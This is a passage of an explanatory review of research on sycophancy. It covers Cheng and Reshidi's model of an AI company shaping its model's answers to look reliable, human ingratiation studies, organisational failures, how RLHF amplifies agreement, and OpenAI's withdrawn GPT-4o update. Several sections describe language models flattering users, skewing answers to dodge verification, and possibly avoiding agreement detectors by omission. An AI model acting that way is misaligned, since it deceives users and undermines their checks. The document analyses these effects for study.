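Cheng and Reshidi apply this reasoning to AI companies. A company might advertise that its model answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly, but a user can infer little from that about how well it will handle her taxes. Each answer she gets therefore both informs her about her taxes and gives her evidence of how reliable the model is on that subject. The company wants the model to look as reliable on taxes as advertised, so that she doesn't switch to a competitor.

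In the December 2026 version of Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the user starts with a belief about some number and doesn't know whether the model's evidence about it is as precise as advertised or less precise. Cheng and Reshidi express precision as the weight an honest answer gives to the evidence, the w in the analyst's formula. In their main example, the advertised precision is 0.97, and the model's domain precision (its precision on the user's topic) is 0.3. An honest answer from the actual model would therefore lie only 30% of the way from the user's belief to the evidence, compared with 97% if the model were as good as advertised.

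The user knows the company's reporting policy, the rule it has set in advance for turning honest assessments into answers. She also knows that a model as good as advertised would give its honest assessment. After reading an answer, she may check it and learn the truth. She then revises the odds that the model is as good as advertised. The company wants the logarithm of those odds to be as high as possible on average, and it gets no separate reward for agreement.

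Sycophantic answers, as before, stop short of the honest assessment, and exaggerated ones go beyond it. The company minimises a loss with three parts, each averaged over the answers the model might give:

loss = mismatch + D × (chance of a check) + (chance of a check) × (distortion)² / 2v

The mismatch measures how far the model's overall distribution of answers is from that of a model as good as advertised. It matters even if the user checks nothing and sees only one answer, because she knows how often each kind of model would give that answer.

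D is the average amount by which checking an honest answer lowers the weaker model's log odds. The weaker model's answers tend to be farther from the truth, so checks count against it even when it reports honestly. With precisions of 0.3 and 0.97, D is about 9.6, which would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 in the model's favour into about 15 to 1 against.

The last part is the extra damage from distortion, meaning the gap between the answer and the honest assessment. v is the variance of the error that a model as good as advertised would still make. The smaller v is, the more suspicious a miss looks.

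Suppose first that the user checks every answer with the same probability, however surprising it is. Cheng and Reshidi's Theorem 1 states that the company should then exaggerate every answer by the same factor. If she believes the number is 100 and the honest assessment is 110, the best answers from the company's point of view are as follows:

| Share of answers checked | Exaggeration factor | Answer |
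|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 118.0 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 111.9 |
| All | 1.06 | 110.6 |

A model as good as advertised relies heavily on its evidence, so its answers range widely around the user's belief. The weaker model's honest answers cluster more closely around that belief. Stretching them by a factor of 1.80 gives them exactly the same spread as the better model's answers. Unless the user checks the answers, she can learn nothing more from them about reliability.

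Checks penalize exaggeration but never remove it. A very small exaggeration noticeably improves the spread, while the penalty is tiny because it depends on the square of the distortion. Cheng and Reshidi correctly conclude that checking every answer equally would only replace flattery with exaggeration, but an answer of 110.6 instead of 110 would rarely matter, and a user who checks everything finds out the truth anyway.

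### Two possible answers or many

The weaker journalist and the AI company both hide weakness by imitating a better source. The journalist agrees with his readers, while the company has its model disagree more strongly, because a better source looks different in the two settings.

When there are only two possible answers and readers strongly expect one of them, a perfect source confirms their expectation more often than a noisy one does. Most of the noisy source's mistakes contradict the more likely answer, because that answer is usually true. An unexpected report therefore looks like an error to readers.

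An estimate can show how much someone trusts their evidence. People should stay near the common view unless their evidence is excellent, so someone whose estimate is far from that view looks well informed.

The set of allowed answers matters as much as the number of possible truths. Suppose the journalist had to give a probability that the accounts were sound. A perfect journalist would always answer 0% or 100%. The weaker one would honestly answer 90% or 63%, and staying close to his readers' 80% wouldn't make him look perfect.

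### Checking surprising answers more often

People usually check answers selectively. A user may look up an answer only if it conflicts with her expectations. Cheng and Reshidi call this surprise-based verification, and it gives the company a reason to keep answers close to what she already believes, because she is less likely to check them.

The company still wants the model's answers to resemble those of a better model, but it now gives less weight to answers that are likely to be checked. With D at 9.6, an answer she checks a quarter of the time gets about one eleventh of the weight it would have if she never checked it. The ideal distribution of answers therefore shifts towards her belief.

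That shift has to outweigh the original reason to exaggerate. In the main example, a model as good as advertised gives answers that match the user's belief only about 56% as often as the weaker model would if it answered honestly. Cheng and Reshidi prove in Theorem 2 that if the shift makes the ideal spread of answers more concentrated around the user's belief than the honest answers are, every policy that is best for the company is sycophantic for some answers.

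In one worked case, the user never checks an answer that exactly matches her belief, and checks up to a quarter of the more surprising ones. The ideal spread of answers then includes answers right at her belief about 2.4 times as often as honest reporting would. The company's best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's assessments and exaggerates only the most surprising ones. If she checked a quarter of all answers, however surprising, the best policy would exaggerate every assessment. She can therefore turn exaggeration into agreement by checking less, if she drops the checks on answers close to her belief.

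How often she checks answers overall matters less than how much more often she checks surprising ones. With the same precisions, Cheng and Reshidi's condition implies that the company would still want some sycophancy if she checked 90% of answers that matched her belief and almost all the others, provided the rate rose steeply enough as answers moved further from her belief. A small rise may not be enough, which is why they say surprising answers must attract sufficiently more checks.

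Which answers the principal checks also affects when the model leans toward her belief. If her checking rate starts to rise only when answers are fairly surprising, the model's best policy can be to exaggerate small departures from her belief, understate medium-sized ones and exaggerate the largest.

Theorem 3 shows that, for any range of assessments over which checking rises with surprise, a company's best policy is sycophantic throughout that range if it advertises high enough precision. A nearly perfect model would almost never miss, so a check that reveals a miss is extremely damaging, and avoiding checks matters more than imitating the better model's spread.

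At that extreme, the company chooses each answer to minimize the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared miss. Suppose the user's belief is 100, with a standard deviation of 20. She checks 20% of answers that match her belief, and another 10 percentage points for every 20 units of difference. The model's honest assessment is 110, with a remaining error variance of 280. If it reports 110, she checks with probability 25%, and the product is 0.25 × 280 = 70. The company does best if the model reports about 107, which is 3 closer to her belief. The chance of a check then falls to 23.5%, while the average squared miss rises only to about 290, so the product falls to 68.

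The theory also predicts that, for a given advertised precision, sycophancy will be most common on topics where the model has some information but falls well short of that precision. Sycophancy should fade when the model is nearly as precise as advertised, because there is little weakness to hide. It should also fade when the model has almost no information, because honest answers would then be so close to the user's belief that they would reveal the model's ignorance.

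Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues (2026), who found that models adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a model gives way more easily when it has weaker evidence for its first answer. A sharper test would be whether sycophancy falls, as the theory predicts, on the topics models know least about.

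### Commitment, known policies and habits of checking

The theory assumes that a company can choose a reporting policy and stick to it. Cheng and Reshidi defend this assumption by arguing that a company can't consider each question as it arrives but can shape its model's general behaviour during training. But no company sets the relation between evidence and answers as exactly as the theory assumes. Training on human preferences could also make a model sycophantic without any reasoning about checks.

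Because the user is assumed to know the policy, she discounts bold answers when the company exaggerates, which limits how far it exaggerates. If she expected honesty and never checked, bolder answers would always look better, and the company would have reason to exaggerate without limit.

It also means she could undo the distortion if she knew which kind of model she was using. If she never checks, the weaker model answers 118 when its honest assessment is 110. But 118 could also be the honest answer of a model as good as advertised, and she can't tell the two apart. Real users rarely know how a company has shaped its model's answers, so they may take 118 as an honest assessment whichever model gave it.

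Cheng and Reshidi take the user's checking as given, which is the hardest of their assumptions to reconcile with the others. She knows the policy and calculates the odds correctly, yet she doesn't change what she checks in response to the company's behaviour. If she knew that answers close to her belief were the distorted ones, she might start checking those.

In an appendix, Cheng and Reshidi show that if answers are honest and she only wants an accurate estimate, it doesn't make sense for her to check surprising answers more often. Answers far from her belief are more likely to come from the better model, so she should worry more about the ones that agree with her. Suppose she starts with even odds that the model is as good as advertised. If the better model has a precision of 0.97 and the worse one 0.3, an answer that exactly matches her belief lowers that chance to 36%. An answer one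 standard deviation away raises it to 64%, and an answer two away raises it to 98%.

Checking surprising answers more often makes sense only if mistakes harm the user more as answers become more surprising, and if that harm grows fast enough to outweigh this effect. For example, her employer might hold her responsible for an error only if she departs from the usual practice. She then has good reason to accept "carry on as before" without checking it, and a company that wants its model to look reliable has good reason to make it give that answer. Agreement may thus result from how the user's own principal judges her, much as Hanson argued about bosses who have bosses.

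### Conditions and predicted distortions

| What the agent wants | Conditions | Predicted distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A different decision (Sobel and Crawford) | The principal can't check the report | A vague report, or no information if their aims differ too much |
| To look competent (Gentzkow and Shapiro) | Two possible answers, one of them expected | Towards the expected answer |
| To look unbiased (Morris) | The principal knows which way a biased adviser would lean | Away from the answer a biased adviser would give |
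| To look well informed (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | The agent doesn't know his own ability and the market expects honesty | Towards the common view |
| To look well informed (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | The agent doesn't know his own ability and the market understands his incentives | A less precise forecast, with no slant |
| To win a contest (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | Many rivals, and only the closest forecast wins | Exaggeration |
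| A small error (Ottaviani and Sørensen) | The market commits to judging only the size of the error | None |
| To look as reliable as advertised (Cheng and Reshidi) | The user checks all answers equally often | Exaggeration |
| To look as reliable as advertised (Cheng and Reshidi) | The user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often | Towards the user's belief for at least some answers |

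## What do experiments and case studies of people show?

In an office, an outsider can rarely tell whether an employee has slanted a report, because nobody recorded what the employee thought before hearing the boss's view. Laboratory researchers can record that opinion first. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval did so in an experiment with 500 students in Lyon, which they reported in *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (2012) and in a revised version, *Ingratiation* (2014).

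### Changing an opinion to suit the manager

The students first rated, from 1 to 100, how much they liked a painting and a piece of reggae, and how strongly they supported a carbon tax and legal status for illegal immigrants. Robin and colleagues then put them in groups of one manager and three workers, which they reshuffled every round. The workers saw the manager's rating on one topic and answered two trivia questions. The manager could look up the workers' scores and ratings, and had to give one worker 10 points and the other two 5 points each. She earned 12 points whatever she decided.

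In the Baseline treatment, workers' original ratings were final. In the Ingratiation treatment, workers could change their rating after seeing the manager's and learning their own quiz score. The manager knew they could do this but couldn't tell who had. In the Random treatment, workers could also change their ratings, but a random draw decided who got the 10 points, so agreeing with the manager couldn't help a worker get them. Comparing the Ingratiation and Random treatments shows how much of the agreement was an attempt to win the larger payment.

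Robin and colleagues measure conformity with an ingratiation index:

index = (original gap − final gap) / original gap

If a manager rates the carbon tax at 80, and a worker who first rated it at 40 now reports 70, the gap shrinks from 40 to 10 and the index is 0.75. A worker who doesn't change their rating scores 0, and one who adopts the manager's rating scores 1.

When the original ratings differed, workers moved closer to the manager in 57% of cases in the Ingratiation treatment and 32% in the Random treatment. The average index, which leaves out workers who moved away from the manager, was 0.42 under Ingratiation and 0.19 under Random. Robin and colleagues conclude that most of the conformity was strategic. "About half" would be safer, since the share depends on whether one counts moves or measures their size. The rest is harder for the economic models to explain, because workers in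 the Random treatment had nothing to gain by agreeing with the manager.

Workers moved less on opinions they held strongly. Workers with low quiz scores tended to move further, perhaps to make up for their scores, though this link was weak.

Managers rewarded workers who agreed with them. In the Baseline treatment, having the best score raised a worker's chance of the larger payment by 32 percentage points, and having the opinion closest to the manager's raised it by 22. In the Ingratiation treatment, the figures were 35 and 10. Managers gave agreement less weight when it might be fake, but they still rewarded it. Of the 71 managers Robin and colleagues could classify, 20 rewarded only performance, 22 rewarded both performance and agreement, 10 rewarded only agreement and 15 rewarded neither. A worker who didn't know which kind of manager he had could gain by agreeing and had little to lose.

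### Three attempts to reduce conformity

In further sessions, Robin and colleagues tried three changes: charging workers one point for changing an opinion, giving all three workers the same four questions to make quiz scores a better guide to ability, and tying the manager's pay to the workers' total score. The table shows the results when workers could change their opinions and managers decided the payments.

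| Change | Did workers conform less? | How often the top scorer got the larger payment, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% |
| Fee for changing an opinion | Yes | 75% |
| Better measure of performance | No | 70% |
| Manager's pay tied to workers' scores | No | 84% |

Only the fee changed what workers did. It raised the share who kept their opinion from 37% to 64%, and from 60% to 95% in the Random treatment. One point was worth about six cents, so the workers who agreed for no reward didn't care much about agreeing.

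A fee would be a poor remedy for slanted reports at work, however, because an analyst often has good reason to move towards his boss's view, and a fee might stop him. This was less of a concern in Lyon, where nobody had much reason to like a painting more because the manager did.

Tying managers' pay to workers' quiz scores changed only how the managers paid workers. The workers kept conforming, which made sense because it carried no penalty and giving the opinion closest to the manager's still raised their chance of the larger payment by about 17 percentage points. The managers' response is more surprising, because the workers had already finished the quiz when managers chose among them, so rewarding the best performer didn't earn the managers anything. The new pay scheme probably just drew their attention to performance. These results come from small groups, with between 13 and 19 managers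 for each change.

The experiment shows ingratiation and favouritism, but it doesn't test Prendergast's mechanism. A worker's taste in reggae has nothing to do with a trivia quiz, so a manager who hears a false opinion loses no information about the work. In Prendergast's model, the boss rewards agreement because it is evidence of careful work. A direct test would give workers private evidence about some fact and a hint of the manager's estimate, then pay them for matching that estimate.

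### Civil servants who know who will judge them

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in China on real jobs that employers can judge only by opinion. It covered 3,785 recent graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships. Each graduate took tasks from two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader. One supervisor's evaluation helped decide whether the graduate got a permanent post, and about 40% eventually did.

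De Janvry and colleagues chose the evaluating supervisor at random. They told some graduates who it would be at the start of the year, and didn't tell the others until the end. They didn't tell the supervisors in either group.

De Janvry and colleagues studied graduates who each had two supervisors, one of whom would evaluate them. When the graduates knew which one, that supervisor rated them significantly higher than the other did, and they put more effort into the tasks he had assigned. When they didn't know, the two supervisors' ratings showed no such gap, and the graduates' work improved. The main measures of improvement were salary and ratings by colleagues and supervisors, though flattery can also raise those ratings. The researchers tested whether the graduates had simply started to please everyone and concluded that they hadn't.

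There is less evidence on flattery itself. The 2021 version describes favours and flattery as prevalent, partly because graduates who knew who their evaluator was were more likely to call the personal relationship a very challenging part of the job. BFI (2022), an economics institute at the University of Chicago, published a more cautious summary under the same title. It says the researchers couldn't observe such behaviour directly and take no strong position on how common it was. The abstract of the published version (2023) mentions only the shift of effort towards tasks the evaluator cares about and can see.

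Hiding the evaluator's identity makes it harder to cater to one person's opinion, but this helps only if the possible evaluators want different things. If two bosses both believe a project will cost 100, an analyst has reason to lean towards 100 whichever one judges him. The graduates changed where they put their effort, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone slanted a report.

### Nokia's late phones

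The decline of Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, shows how slanted reports can affect large decisions. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about a third in 2010. By then it had failed to produce a phone to match Apple's iPhone, and Microsoft later bought its phone business. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) reconstructs the decline from 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

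Nokia's top managers understood the threat from the iPhone. They had good specifications for it about a year before its launch, and a senior colleague recalled the chief executive bringing up touch screens at every executive meeting. They also knew that Symbian, their main smartphone operating system, was inferior to Apple's and would take years to replace. They didn't admit this publicly because they feared that sales would collapse.

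Middle managers knew less about the competition. Many sincerely thought the iPhone was a bad phone because the first model lacked 3G, the faster mobile internet of the time. But they knew more about Nokia's own software and privately doubted they could meet the deadlines they had accepted.

They kept much of this from their superiors. One middle manager recalled a supervisor asking for the points on a chart to be moved to make a better impression on executives. Another unit kept quiet about an expected delay, hoping a different unit would have to admit one first. A top manager said that phones came out one or two years late, but people always said they were one or two months from being ready. Executives therefore never started bigger improvements that would have taken six months, because these seemed to mean a long delay to a nearly finished phone.

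Vuori and Huy attribute the optimism mainly to middle managers' fear of their superiors and colleagues. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their peers, and managers who worried about losing their jobs or their projects. Top managers also favoured people who brought good news. One software manager who wouldn't promise the impossible lost some of his responsibilities because, he said, someone else always said yes.

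The top managers couldn't easily check what they heard, because none of them was a software expert. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs at Apple, who also frightened his subordinates but understood the technology well enough that they couldn't mislead him about it. The comparison is brief and relies on published accounts of Apple, but it suggests that fear does the most damage to reports the boss can't check.

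Nokia fits Prendergast's model only loosely. Its middle managers told frightened executives what the executives hoped to hear, which wasn't necessarily what they already believed. The truth also became clear whenever a phone was late, so Nokia could have judged people by whether they kept their promises.

The interviewees didn't describe much calculation either. One middle manager knew that he would suffer more later if he hid a problem, but he put off mentioning it, as people put off going to the dentist. Honesty was already in his long-term interest, so a contract that rewarded it in the long run might not have helped him.

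Vuori and Huy collected these memories between 2012 and 2014, when everyone knew the company had declined, and people may find it more comfortable to blame fear than incompetence or ambition. They checked the accounts against internal documents and press reports from the time of the events, some of which mention fear. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points. The study is strong evidence that reports were rosier than the facts, but it can't show that honest reports would have saved the company, and Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause of its decline.

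### Challenger and Wells Fargo

McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, argues that the same process explains Nokia's decline, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and a fraud at Wells Fargo. The Challenger and Wells Fargo cases fit this explanation less well than Nokia's does.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after an O-ring seal in a booster rocket failed. The night before, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had recommended against launching in the cold. A NASA manager asked the company to reconsider. During a private discussion, a Thiokol executive reportedly told the head of engineering, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." The head of engineering reversed his position, and the launch went ahead.

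McEntire's introduction says that engineers knew of the danger and signed off anyway, but the fuller account later in the paper shows that they reported it and were overruled. Thiokol's management may well have given in to please an important customer, but that doesn't explain why NASA had kept flying after earlier missions came back with damaged seals. McEntire explains this using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people regarded it as routine. Someone who had come to believe this could sincerely report that the risk was acceptable.

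At Wells Fargo, employees opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2002 and 2016. The bank set quotas for new accounts, and staff who missed them could lose their jobs. Quotas explain this much better than a wish to please managers does, since employees didn't need to know what their managers believed or be liked by them. The count of new accounts didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it was still a captured metric because staff could raise it without finding a customer who wanted an account. A wish to avoid bad news may help explain why the bank discounted complaints to its ethics hotline, but McEntire's short description doesn't give enough evidence to tell.

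### Dysmemic pressure

McEntire calls the common process dysmemic pressure, a tendency for ideas and reports to spread through an organisation when they help the people who pass them on but harm the organisation as a whole. McEntire takes from Crawford and Sobel the idea that messages become vaguer as interests diverge, and from Prendergast the idea that subjective evaluation produces conformity.

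Research on cultural evolution shows that people remember simple messages more easily than complicated ones, and that they copy high-status colleagues and the majority. Once most people report that a project is on track, anyone who disagrees looks like the problem. This could explain why false optimism lasts after the people who started it have left, which the economic models of one agent and one principal don't address.

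According to McEntire, the pressure is strongest when the person who receives a report also evaluates the reporter, when consequences are slow to appear, and when claims are difficult to check. Steep hierarchies and jobs that are hard to leave make it worse. Nokia meets all these conditions. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could presumably have checked a sample of new accounts easily by calling the customers. NASA got feedback after every flight, but it drew the wrong lesson from a run of safe landings.

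McEntire also writes the theory as a formula:

dysmemic pressure ∝ f(incentive divergence, transmission ease, verification cost)

McEntire describes this formula as a heuristic, and it specifies only that pressure rises with each of the three inputs. Nobody has defined the function f or a way to measure its inputs, so a company can't use the formula to work out whether it would gain more from cheaper checks or from having someone else evaluate the reporter.

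The three cases can't test the theory, because McEntire chose them for having failed. Suppose that in 90% of large organisations the people who receive reports also evaluate the reporters, and that this makes no difference to whether an organisation fails. There would still be about a 73% chance that three failures picked at random all had this feature. A test would have to include organisations that met the conditions and did well, as Apple under Jobs may have done. McEntire accepts that the theory still needs testing and suggests comparing organisations that differ in how well information travels.

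The Chinese experiment offers some independent support for the condition about evaluators. Both supervisors depended on the graduates' work, but the graduates favoured the one who would evaluate them. McEntire proposes separating the two roles, for example by having auditors report to the board. But an auditor whose promotion depends on the managers she audits still has much the same reason to reassure them. McEntire therefore argues that auditors need budgets, reporting lines and career prospects that those managers don't control.

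## How does training on approval make language models agree?

Companies that build chatbots have much the same problem as Prendergast's boss. They can't check most answers against an outcome, so they train their models on people's opinions of the answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit of agreeing in the model.

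### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers call the second model, which learns to predict raters' choices between answers, the reward model. They need it because training takes far more ratings than people could supply. It gives every answer a score. In the most common version, the gap between two scores determines how often people should prefer one answer to the other:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

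Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 point means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model that pursued the score alone would exploit them. The developer therefore also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, the one that training started with:

objective = average score − penalty weight × distance from the original model

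The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the different answers have shifted.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this objective does to agreement. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does. (It doesn't.) The original model is equally likely to agree with her or correct her. The reward model scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher, and the penalty weight is 0.5. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score ÷ penalty weight), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agreeing answer gains a factor of e², or about 7.4:

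chance of agreeing = 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) = 88%

The raters preferred agreement 73% of the time, but the trained model agrees 88% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the model would have agreed 73% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With a weight of 0.1, it would agree 88% of the time even if the raters had preferred agreement only 55% of the time. The developer's choice of penalty weight can therefore affect how often the model agrees as much as the raters' preferences do.

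The result also depends on the original model's knowledge. If it had agreed with this mistake 1% of the time, the same 1-point lead and penalty weight of 0.5 would have raised agreement to just 7%.

### When agreement grows and when it shrinks

Answers vary in quality, so scores vary among both agreeing answers and corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with false claims grows exactly when the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(score ÷ penalty weight) than its corrections do. In other words, agreement grows when agreeing answers make up a larger share of the answers the reward model scores highly than of the original model's answers overall.

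If the penalty is heavy, training changes the model only slightly, so comparing average scores is enough to predict whether agreement rises. A few outstanding answers can decide the result when the penalty is light. Suppose the model starts out agreeing 50% of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1 and 99 out of 100 corrections score 0, but the hundredth is clear and tactful enough to score 5. Training then raises agreement to 60% with a penalty weight of 2, but lowers it to 3% with a weight of 0.5. A few unusually charming agreeing answers could instead push agreement up.

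Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that took the user's side and 64 that stuck to the facts, and the reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Training on these scores should therefore make a model correct people less often on those prompts and more often on the rest.

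They tested the prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This result mostly follows from the setup, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. In a more realistic test, they compared a publicly released model before and after reinforcement learning. It was more sycophantic afterwards, but this was only one pair of models.

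The 30–40% figure also depends on how the answers were generated. Shapira and colleagues told the model to support the user in one case and to put accuracy first in the other, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. The largest of the three reward models had only about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Other reward models vary widely in how they respond to a user's suggestion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often a reward model that had favoured the correct answer switches to a wrong one once the user suggests it. On school mathematics, the rate was 60% for a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters and 25% for a Skywork model with 8 billion. DeBERTa, an older model, switched 87% of the time.

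### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim, just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the muscle example, the amount is 1 point, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead and keeps agreement at 50%. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in sycophancy, this one changes the results of ordinary training the least.

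A model that agreed with half of its users' mistakes before training would still do so afterwards, though a developer could set a larger penalty. The harder problem is knowing when the user is wrong, because the penalty applies only then. A developer can check a user's answer to a trivia question, but not a user's opinion of the value of an untried business plan.

The developer also needs software that detects agreement. A model may learn to avoid detection, for example by endorsing a claim through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact correction, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

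### How much raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, raters should favour agreement most when judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest having someone else judge the answers, though they present this as a conjecture.

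In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined three collections of human ratings. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, a collection released by Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. This gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three collections, the two answers most often tied on agreeableness.

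Much of this preference was reasonable, since raters often favoured agreement with true claims. But when users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was still more agreeable by a margin of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment the margin was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so its result fits the conjecture about shared mistakes. However, the collections also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, any of which could explain the gap.

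Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by generally preferring agreement. But even a weak preference could do harm. Raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, excluding ties. If that rate held for answers to a false claim, training with a penalty weight of 0.5 would raise agreement from 50% to 67%.

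Replacing human raters with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

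### Agreement before preference training

Language models go through other training before they are trained on preferences, the stage that most explanations of sycophancy focus on. Pre-training teaches them to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches them to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table averages the results across the three models.

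| Test | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged (SycEval) | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them (ELEPHANT) | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

On the first test, models became less sycophantic as training went on. On the second and third, most of the increase in sycophancy came from training on example answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after the example-answer stage came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

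These results count against treating human ratings as the main source of sycophancy in every model. A company that removed the bias from its ratings but kept training on deferential example answers could end up with a chatbot about as sycophantic as before. The results are still consistent with the mathematics of amplification, which predicts that preference training will reduce agreement whenever corrections earn higher scores.

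Approval may also influence the example answers. People write some of them, and other language models write many of the rest. If those models had learned from human ratings, the new model would pick up their habits before its own preference training began. Yang and colleagues' comparison of stages can't separate this effect from other reasons why example answers might be agreeable. The three models in that comparison are also much smaller than leading commercial ones, and none learned from the ratings of millions of live users.

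### A model that misreads approval

In both of these accounts, a model becomes agreeable because something in its training favours agreement. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model could become sycophantic even though users prefer honesty.

Suppose users approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of sycophantic ones. A model that learned both rates would choose honesty. But Xu and colleagues assume that the model can't treat honesty and agreement as separate qualities. They assume it counts approval of one as disapproval of the other, so its estimates of the two rates must add up to 100%.

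A model that always agreed would receive 60% approval and estimate that honest answers would receive only 40%. It would keep agreeing, so it would never collect the data that would correct this estimate. A model that started out always honest would receive 80% approval, estimate 20% for agreement, and stay honest. In this example, a model that mixed the two would drift towards constant agreement if it already agreed more than 75% of the time.

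If users approved of fewer than half of the answers of each kind, the model would switch back and forth, because whichever kind it tried would look worse than the other. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if users not only prefer it but approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones.

The two theories imply different remedies. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, a developer can stop agreement from growing by removing its advantage in the scores. In Xu and colleagues' theory, agreement can persist even when honesty already has the advantage, so the developer must make agreement actively unpopular or get the model to distinguish agreement from honesty.

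But the trap can arise only if people rate answers separately, as users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If raters instead choose between an honest answer and a sycophantic one, the two approval rates do add up to 100%, so whichever answer they prefer gets more than half.

Standard reinforcement learning also gives a model some protection, because it typically tries several answers and compares their scores. Training can therefore measure what an alternative answer earns, unless the model has almost stopped producing it. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families matched their predictions. This shows that models can behave as the theory describes, but not that real chatbots became sycophantic in this way.

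### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how approval can mislead a developer in both training and testing a model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

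The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

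OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

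OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later described the release as the wrong decision.

The user trial was supposed to be a check on training, but both relied on whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in both. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

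The expert testers were also giving opinions, but they had spent a lot of time with earlier versions and were comparing the model with OpenAI's written description of how it should behave. Opinions can be useful evidence when they come from people the model hasn't been trained to please.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. In OpenAI's account, the model's agreement was a mistake, whereas in Cheng and Reshidi's theory a company chooses agreement to make its model look reliable.

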